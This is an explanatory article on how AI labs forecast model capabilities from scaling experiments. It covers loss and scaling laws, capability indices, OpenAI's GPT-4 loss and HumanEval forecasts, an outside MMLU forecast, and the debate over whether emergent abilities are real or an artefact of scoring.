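# Predicting next-generation AI model capabilities from internal scaling experiments

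## What laboratories measure before a large training run

Companies that train large AI models try to forecast how a model will perform before they pay for it. The usual method is extrapolation, in which engineers train a series of much smaller models in the same way, measure how the results improve with size, and extend the trend to the planned model. OpenAI published such a forecast for GPT-4 in 2023, and in late 2026 OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both published their successive models' scores on the measure that these forecasts mostly use. A good forecast saves money, because a failed run at full size wastes months of work on very expensive chips. It also gives a company time to prepare. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists better decisions about safety and deployment among the benefits of knowing a model's abilities before training.

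### Pretraining, tokens and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with pretraining. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, short chunks such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then compares those probabilities with the actual next token, adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

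The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Loss is the average of these penalties over "held-out" text, meaning text that the developers kept out of the training data. Perplexity is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it expresses the same information on another scale. A model with a loss of 1.6 has a perplexity of about 5, which means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity", the term OpenAI prefers, is therefore another name for loss.

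Prediction is also linked to data compression. An efficient code uses few bits for likely symbols and many for unlikely ones, so a model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes modern AI methods as mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus.

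A loss figure means little unless readers know what text it was measured on. For GPT-4, OpenAI used code from its internal codebase, which was large, convenient and absent from the training set. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar choice for the 2026 figures, measuring 13 models on one fixed set drawn from its codebase. Loss also depends on how the text is split into tokens, as the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average loss per token rises even if it predicts the whole passage equally well. Two models from one company can be compared fairly when they are measured on the same text with the same tokens, but figures published by different companies usually can't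 be.

### Fitting a curve through small runs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

At the largest scale a laboratory cannot afford to try dozens of settings and keep the best, which is the reason OpenAI gave for wanting training that behaves predictably across sizes. With small models it can. So engineers first settle on a training recipe: the architecture, the data, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and the later training stages. They train perhaps half a dozen models with that recipe, each with several times the compute of the one before, and record each model's final loss on the same held-out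 text. Then they fit a curve, a "scaling law", through the points. The form that OpenAI used for GPT-4 was

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute, in any convenient unit. OpenAI set GPT-4's own compute to 1, which let it publish the curve without disclosing how much compute the model used. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because some of any text is unpredictable. For example, nobody can deduce what name a programmer will pick for a new variable. The term aC^b is the part of the loss that more compute can reduce. Its exponent b is negative, so the term shrinks as C grows, and it shrinks faster the further b is from zero. The constant a is the value of the term when C equals 1.

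In an invented example, a = 1, b = −0.05 and c = 0.6, so L = C^(−0.05) + 0.6. The planned large run is at C = 1.

| Training compute (large run = 1) | Part that compute can lower | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 1.58 | 2.18 |
| 1/100 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the loss remaining above the floor, so each further reduction of the same size takes more compute. The first hundredfold increase in the table lowers the loss by 0.33, the second lowers it by 0.26, and another beyond the large run would lower it by only 0.21.

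The laboratory does not know a, b and c beforehand and must estimate them from the small runs. The floor is hard to estimate because the small models' losses are far above it. If the engineers ignored the floor and drew a pure power law (a straight line on logarithmic axes) through the two smaller runs in the table, they would forecast a loss of 1.58 for the large run, slightly below the true value of 1.60. Extended by another factor of 100 in compute, the same line gives 1.35, while the true value is 1.39. The error grows with the extrapolation ratio, which is the compute of the predicted run divided by that of the largest run used to make the prediction. In this example, the error is about 0.02 at a ratio of 100 and about 0.04 at a ratio of 10,000.

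The idea became standard after Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in 2020. They found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They also concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

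That advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a lab should roughly triple both. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, on a wide range of tests. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on far less data, using about the same compute.

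A scaling law describes one training recipe. Small runs with the 2020 balance of model size and data would have given a good forecast of a large model with that balance, but would have underestimated what the same compute could achieve once someone found a better balance.

### Reinforcement learning and capability indices

After pretraining, a model goes through a second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), in which its answers are scored and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, lead author on the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants. Pretraining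 loss does not depend on RL, so Kaplan claims only that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Measurements of pretraining alone leave out more than they used to. GPT-4 was trained with reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback after pretraining, and OpenAI found that the finished model did no better on multiple-choice exams, on average, than the pretrained version. Developers later used RL to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and RL matters a great deal for these models. Mowshowitz thinks that measuring only pretraining now misses at least half of what matters.

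Tracking the capabilities of finished models requires downstream scores, which are results on tasks people care about, such as coding or science questions. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because a test that separates this year's models was too hard for models from three years ago and will be too easy for later ones. A capability index addresses this problem by combining results from many tests into one number.

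The best-known public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the index gives every model a capability M, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

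1 / (1 + e^(−s(M − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the capability index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

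A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. It doesn't use compute or release dates, so any relation between ECI and compute is a finding rather than an assumption. A model is included only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a test that it fails or aces completely gives little information about its capability. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The index inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including the possibility that developers train towards particular tests.

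Models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with RL accounting for much of the gain. Epoch AI's public table, using data from September 2026, shows a slightly smaller difference (about 129 for the first GPT-4o and 147 for o3).

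Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document on capabilities and safety that accompanies the model), the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Because few tests and models link the internal scores to the external ones, Anthropic warns against comparing AECI figures with public ECI figures. The top of the scale is the least certain part, because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough for its best model. For example, the later system card for Claude Opus 5 gives an estimated AECI of 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. Each update refits the whole index, so older models' scores also shift slightly.

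### Four kinds of inside knowledge

A forecaster with no inside contacts can do much of this forecasting in an afternoon. Epoch AI publishes its scores and a straight line through the record-setting models since the first reasoning models of September 2024. The line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Extended to 1 January 2027, it reaches about 170, and the 90% interval for the next record-setting model runs from 166 to 176. That interval spans nearly nine months of progress at the current rate, which leaves room for a more precise forecast. Laboratory staff know at least four more things.

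Before a large training run, laboratories measure the results of small ones. Outsiders can train small models of their own, but not with a laboratory's recipe. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose GPT-4's size, architecture, data, training method or compute. Even the losses of finished models are sensitive, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki conceded that publishing the company's losses would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

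Staff also use unreleased models. Anthropic's employees, for example, worked extensively with Claude Opus 5 before its release. Strictly speaking, this is observation rather than forecasting. Staff learn early what everyone else will learn at launch, but it is much less clear whether they learn anything about the next model.

Knowing about new methods helps in a different way, because a new method can make the old curve obsolete, as Chinchilla's did. When the AECI rose faster than before with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details private. Someone who knew about that research in advance might have expected a break in the trend, if they could tell that the research would still work at full scale.

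Forecasting with a scaling law also requires a value for planned compute, C, even when a, b and c are known exactly. The people who order the chips have a better idea of next year's C than anyone else, but their advantage may be small because data centres and their power connections are large and hard to hide.

These four advantages may not be equally useful, though it is easy to lump them together as "what the labs know". A precise forecast of loss may do little to help predict what a model will be able to do, and secret information may add little if the public trend line already leads to the same answer. Which of these advantages improve a forecast beyond what public information allows, and by how much?

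## GPT-4: what OpenAI forecast from small models

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, along with a technical report containing two forecasts that its engineers had made from much smaller models. They had forecast GPT-4's loss and its success at writing short computer programs. Nobody outside the company had those small models, so the forecasts are a good case for studying the value of inside data.

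OpenAI prepared for these forecasts by rebuilding its training software over two years, according to *GPT-4*, the post that announced the model. Engineers used GPT-3.5 as a "test run" to find and fix bugs. GPT-4 then became OpenAI's first large model whose training performance the company could predict accurately beforehand. Knowing the theory was evidently not enough, since OpenAI staff had helped write the standard paper on scaling laws in 2020.

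### The loss forecast

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the results of smaller models trained with the same methodology. None of these models used more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The engineers made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results from it. OpenAI reports that the fit predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", and GPT-4 lies on the fitted curve in the published chart. The company gave neither the fitted constants nor the size of the error, so readers can only judge the accuracy from the chart.

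OpenAI measured loss on its own unpublished code, so GPT-4 could not score well by having memorised the text. Memorisation is a real danger with public tests, and OpenAI had to drop its results on BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks, after discovering that parts of it were in GPT-4's training data. Loss also gives a graded measurement at every token. If a model raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 2%, its penalty on that token falls by 0.69, whereas a pass-or-fail test would show no change because the model's best guess is still wrong. This is probably why OpenAI found loss less noisy than other measures when it compared models of very different sizes.

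Loss on OpenAI's code is a limited measure because few people care how well a model predicts that code. A low loss suggests a strong model, but a safety team can't tell from it whether the model can help a chemist or pass a law exam.

OpenAI made the prediction after the run had begun, so it can't have informed the decision to start. The stated purpose was to verify that OpenAI's training methods worked at scale. If a large run's final loss is well above the predicted loss, the run probably has a fault, such as a badly chosen setting that did no harm in small models. Without a prediction to compare the result with, engineers may never notice the fault.

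### The coding forecast

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. A model reads a description of a Python function, writes the function, and passes if its code survives a set of automatic tests. Since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, each problem has a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI extrapolated these pass rates from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, using the formula

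−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α · C^(−k)

Here P is a group of problems, E_P is the average over that group, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Engineers take the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, average the logarithms and reverse the sign. The result falls as a power law as compute grows.

OpenAI didn't explain why it used logarithms, but it probably did so because they make a pass rate behave like a loss. The probability that a model writes a particular program is the product of the probabilities of the program's tokens, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. If the loss per token improves smoothly with compute, the logarithm of the pass rate should improve fairly smoothly too. This progress is hard to see in the plain pass rates of small models. If three successively larger models solve a problem in 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of attempts, all three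 look like failures on an ordinary chart, but the natural logarithm of the pass rate rises by 2.3 at each step.

This method requires measuring very low pass rates. A small model may need thousands of attempts to solve a problem once, and if it never succeeds, the logarithm of its pass rate is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore restricted the formula to problems that every model solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty buckets based on the smaller models' performance. Averaging within a bucket also helped because performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

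OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before training began, though it named no outside party that held them. It published a chart for only the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. It described the other predictions as almost as good. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. OpenAI did not explain the miss or say how large it was. The formula may be at fault, because it has no floor and so implies that pass rates approach 100% with enough compute. Even a strong model may still occasionally fail an easy problem, for instance because the description is ambiguous, and in an easy bucket those would be most of the remaining failures.

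This forecast was more useful than the loss forecast, but narrower than it sounds. It predicted an average of logarithms, which does not translate directly into a test score. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have an average pass rate of 50%, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. So OpenAI did not publish a forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which turned out to be 67%. The exclusion of the hardest problems is a more important limitation, because the method only extends trends in what small models can already do occasionally. It cannot forecast when larger models will gain abilities that small models never show.

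### Hindsight neglect

OpenAI conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict and gave an example from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the contest, which received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11 of them.

One winner was a task called hindsight neglect. The prompt describes ten bets and correctly labels each gambler's decision as right or wrong. In all ten, the sensible bets happen to win and the foolish ones lose. The model must then judge a final bet that breaks this pattern. For example, David plays a game with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. A player loses $46.70 on average, so David chose badly, but a model that has learned to judge bets by their results will answer that he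 chose well.

Small models scored near chance on this task. At around 10²² FLOP of training compute, models began to learn the misleading pattern and fell below chance. Among OpenAI's models, accuracy dropped as size increased across three GPT-3 models and was lower again for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then scored 100%, whereas extending the trend would have predicted a further drop. An accurate forecast of loss would not have helped, because loss had been improving while accuracy fell.

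There had been some evidence that such a reversal could happen. In November 2022, four months before GPT-4's release, Wei, Kim and colleagues published *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, in which they tested Google's PaLM on the prize tasks. The largest PaLM model had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. On six of the 11 tasks, including hindsight neglect, performance fell as models got larger and then recovered. Wei and colleagues suggested that such tasks contain an easier "distractor" task, which in hindsight neglect is to check whether the gambler won. On this hypothesis, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models ignore it and do the real task. The researchers called the hypothesis speculative and did not test it.

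A forecaster who had read that paper would have known that reversals were possible, but would have had trouble predicting which tasks would show them. In Memo Trap, a model must finish a famous quotation with an unexpected word. Wei and colleagues counted it among the tasks on which PaLM recovered, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than every GPT-3 model. Another task, Into the Unknown, requires a model to choose which of two facts would help explain an event. PaLM's performance on this task kept getting worse as the model grew, but GPT-4 did well.

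It is also unclear whether compute caused the jump. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belonged to the same series as its predecessors, or whether the version in OpenAI's chart had been trained with reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had changed its training method, the trend across older models was not a fair basis for a forecast. Whatever the cause, the weakness did not return. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on hindsight neglect for most of the models it covers.

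### What OpenAI did not forecast or disclose

OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on 34 exams, counting different sections and difficulty levels separately, and on seven academic benchmarks. It published a forecast for part of one benchmark, HumanEval, and for none of the exams. The results were uneven:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
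| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| US bar exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of human candidates on the bar exam, up from roughly the bottom tenth for GPT-3.5. Its score did not improve on the writing exam and fell slightly in the mathematics contest. OpenAI could not have predicted this pattern from a single loss figure. Scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU are particularly hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the wrong answers, because a model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the specific wrong options as well as to the right one.

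OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, compute and other technical details, citing competition and safety. Without the compute figure, outsiders can see that the extrapolation worked but can't reuse it to forecast the next model.

OpenAI also did not report how many forecasts it attempted, an omission that matters more for judging how well laboratories can predict capabilities. It wrote that it could predict "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance. It may have tried two measures and succeeded with both, or tried 20 and reported the best. Suppose that each benchmark forecast had a 20% chance of looking very accurate by luck. A success on a single attempt would be fairly impressive. With ten independent attempts, however, the chance of at least one lucky success would be 89%, so a published success would be very weak evidence of forecasting skill.

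I don't think this problem affects the two forecasts equally.

OpenAI had little room to pick a flattering target when it forecast loss, because loss was the obvious thing to predict and years of published work had led researchers to expect a power law. The coding forecast involved more choices, including which benchmark to use, whether to take the logarithm of the pass rate, which problems to leave out and which difficulty bucket to display. Registering predictions early helps prevent a company from adjusting them afterwards, but not from staying quiet about the ones that fail. To its credit, OpenAI reported the miss on the easiest bucket. The two forecasts are good evidence that such predictions can succeed, but they give little indication of how often they do.

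OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before future large training runs began, and that it hoped others would do the same. If such a register were public and complete, outsiders could count the predictions that failed.

### An outsider's forecast

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, Stephen McAleese posted a forecast of the model based only on public information. He tried to predict its MMLU score, for which OpenAI published no forecast.

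McAleese began with compute. He guessed that OpenAI had used between 2,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for one to six months, which gave a median of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. From that figure, and from a remark by OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, he settled on 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens. He put these into the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

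L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The floor is 1.69, the model's limited size adds 0.06 and its limited data adds 0.12, for a loss of about 1.87. Finally, he drew a straight line through the estimated losses and MMLU scores of five earlier models, from GPT-J at 27.3% to PaLM at 69.3%. On that line, each 0.01 reduction in loss raises the MMLU score by about two percentage points.

McAleese's *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* gives the resulting forecast as 79.4%, against an actual score of 86.4%. He correctly predicted that GPT-4 would beat the record of 75.2%, and he considered an error of 8% fairly accurate. A commenter objected that comparing mistakes makes more sense near the top of a scale. GPT-4 got 13.6% of the questions wrong, while McAleese had predicted 20.6%, about 50% more. The objection is reasonable, but the forecast is still respectable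 given that it relied on limited public information.

Inside information would have helped McAleese most with his compute estimate. He later cited an Epoch AI estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times his own. Using that figure in his formula, with model size and data raised in equal proportion, gives a loss of 1.83, from which the straight line predicts an MMLU score of about 87%. His low compute estimate could therefore account for nearly the whole error, and everyone running the project knew the true figure without needing the secret small runs.

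OpenAI's staff had other advantages. They knew that GPT-3.5 had scored 70%, a result McAleese believed the company had not published before. The newest OpenAI model on his line was GPT-3, at 43.9%. The staff also had GPT-4 itself, which finished training about seven months before its release, so they could give it the test.

The loss forecast is harder to check from outside OpenAI. McAleese read a loss of about 1.2 bits per word from OpenAI's chart and converted it to 1.73 in the natural-logarithm units of his formula. He divided by the natural logarithm of 2 when he should have multiplied, and the correct figure is 0.83. Even that figure can't be used to test his forecast of 1.87, because OpenAI measured its loss on code and the Chinchilla formula describes a different body of text.

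The match at 87% was probably partly luck. Epoch AI's figure is an outside estimate, and the line was fitted to only five models. The line also reaches a perfect score at a loss of 1.77, well above the lowest loss the formula allows, so the relationship can't stay linear. The formula describes the Chinchilla recipe and doesn't account for any improvements OpenAI had made since. McAleese said the biggest limitation of his approach was that it ignored algorithmic advances.

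## Emergent abilities: how sudden jumps arise from smooth loss

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from far smaller models, but extrapolating from smaller models gave the wrong direction of change for its performance on hindsight neglect. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), written by Anthropic researchers a year before GPT-4's release, argued that this combination is normal. It made a comparison with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any single day. Loss is an average over an enormous variety of text, and any one task makes up a tiny fraction of that text. Suppose that three-digit sums make up one in every million tokens, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to nearly zero. The model has learned to add three-digit numbers, but this lowers its average loss by only 0.000005.

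Three-digit addition is the clearest of three examples of a sudden jump. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where guessing earns 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. The third example is less striking, with Google's code-writing models going from 6% to 13% as their size doubled.

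### The jumps reported in 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. When performance is plotted against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

The examples came from published results for five model families. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and LaMDA's, from Google, at about 10²³. Similar jumps appeared when models unscrambled the letters of a word or answered questions in Persian. Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand to learn which kinds tend to show jumps, and found no clear pattern. Jumps were relatively common on tasks involving analogies or truthfulness and relatively rare on arithmetic tasks, although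 arithmetic is the best-known case.

A lab may be unable to predict a new ability from its own smaller models. The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is one example. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it, and scores were flat across the smaller ones, so OpenAI's researchers had no upward trend to extrapolate. They suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a different kind of model at a similar size. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, with about eight times the compute, and it beat chance.

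Some techniques also help only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ training FLOP. Instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models worse at 7 × 10²¹ FLOP and below, and better at 10²³. A laboratory that tried either technique only on small models would probably have dropped it.

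These thresholds, like scaling laws, seem to be specific to a training recipe. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, even though PaLM had used less training compute. Wei and colleagues thought better data or architecture might explain the difference.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. For example, suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model has the same independent chance *p* of getting each token right, the chance of a fully correct answer is *p*¹⁰.

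| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 82% |

The first two steps down the table each raise accuracy per token by 0.20. But the step from 0.50 to 0.70 adds less than 3 percentage points to the final score, while the step from 0.70 to 0.90 adds 32. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the model had suddenly learned the task.

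Small tests make the jump look sharper still. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so a slow rise looks like a flat line on the chart. OpenAI avoided this problem in its coding forecast by using repeated attempts and the logarithm of the success rate.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit. Errors tend to cluster, since a model that fails to carry a digit may get the next digit wrong as well. If every wrong answer were wrong in every token, 70% accuracy per token would give 70% fully correct answers, and there would be no jump. Real tasks lie somewhere between fully independent and fully clustered errors.

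To test the idea, they had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the models on exact answers, performance showed the familiar jump as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, and performance improved gradually. With a larger set of test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers.

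They also checked the emergent abilities that Wei had listed from BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives a point if the model puts the most probability on the correct option. That figure would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two rules anyway. In a more convincing test, LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

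Finally, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment designed to create jumps on purpose. Small networks were trained to reconstruct images. As the networks grew, their average error fell smoothly, but the number of images reconstructed to within a strict cutoff rose suddenly. This proves that scoring can produce a jump, but not that it produced the ones reported in 2022.

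Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete at best. They pointed out that performance also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, which need no long answers, and on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlapping text. Schaeffer and colleagues have a fair reply to both points. The score on a multiple-choice question changes from 0 to 1 when the correct option overtakes the others, even if it was catching up gradually. In their simulations, small changes in the error rate per token also caused sharp changes in BLEU and ROUGE.

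"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) also contains evidence both for and against the scoring explanation. It reports LaMDA's loss on the correct answers to six emergent tasks. On all six, the loss improved with model size even while the score stayed near chance, as the scoring explanation predicts. But on the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve also bent at the point where the score began to rise sharply. A change in scoring can't account for a bend in the loss itself. Scoring probably exaggerated many of these jumps but did not create all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

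### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

Long answers can't explain why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Schaeffer and a larger team took up that problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. They ran five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a mark:

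1. Take the log-likelihood of the correct option, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it among everything it could write.
2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, to get the correct option's share.
4. Mark the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

At each step, they measured how closely the result for a single question tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-likelihood had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The second step did not change the correlations, because the main measure was rank correlation and the conversion leaves the models in the same order. After the third step, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75, and the fourth step weakened the correlations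 further.

Predictability therefore falls most at the third step, where the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. The model is right if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the three wrong options, giving each 0.2, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. A scaling law that predicts only the probability of the correct answer can't distinguish these cases.

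A larger model can even do worse on a question while becoming more confident in the right answer, as in this invented example:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Log-likelihood of the correct option | −3.9 | −2.3 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong options | 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.15, 0.025, 0.025 |
| Correct option's share | 50% | 33% |
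| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model has learned that the reply should be one of the listed options, so it gives all of them more probability. It has also learned something that makes it favor one wrong option. The log-likelihood of the correct answer has improved a lot, but accuracy and the Brier score have both got worse.

This pattern is plausible. In the open models, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect options both usually rose with compute. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the incorrect ones varied by many orders of magnitude. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in three emergent multiple-choice tasks. The average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers moved together as models grew, then separated at a certain scale, and accuracy rose sharply.

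Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a long test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of them was close to beating the correct answer. I'd put it less strongly, because random flips should partly cancel over hundreds of questions, though errors will not cancel where a whole generation of models chooses the same plausible wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which totals over many benchmarks were easier to predict than individual tasks, which is encouraging for capability indices such as the ECI.

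Their study explains why prediction is hard, but it doesn't test a forecast. Its correlations use every model in a family, including the largest, and no model had more than 13 billion parameters. The obvious remedy is to fit a separate trend to each wrong option of each question, but it is unknown whether those trends would extrapolate.

### Whether a better metric solves the problem

If scoring hides steady progress, a forecaster can measure the progress directly. This works best where small models already show some signal. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that a steep but smooth curve can look like a sudden jump when it is plotted from only five models spread over many orders of magnitude. With many more models, performance on four BIG-Bench tasks labelled emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves, and results from models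 scoring only slightly above chance were often enough to predict where the steep part would begin.

Some jumps still appear when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. All three began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The Brier score depends on the wrong options too, which may partly explain this pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations, though these were found within single training runs, not between models of different sizes.

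Small models can also have hard limits on what they can compute. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. At a given difficulty, a transformer with too few layers cannot solve the task at all. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage explanation. The result shows that real thresholds are possible, but the task was built to need a certain number of layers, so it is weak evidence of how many ordinary abilities work this way.

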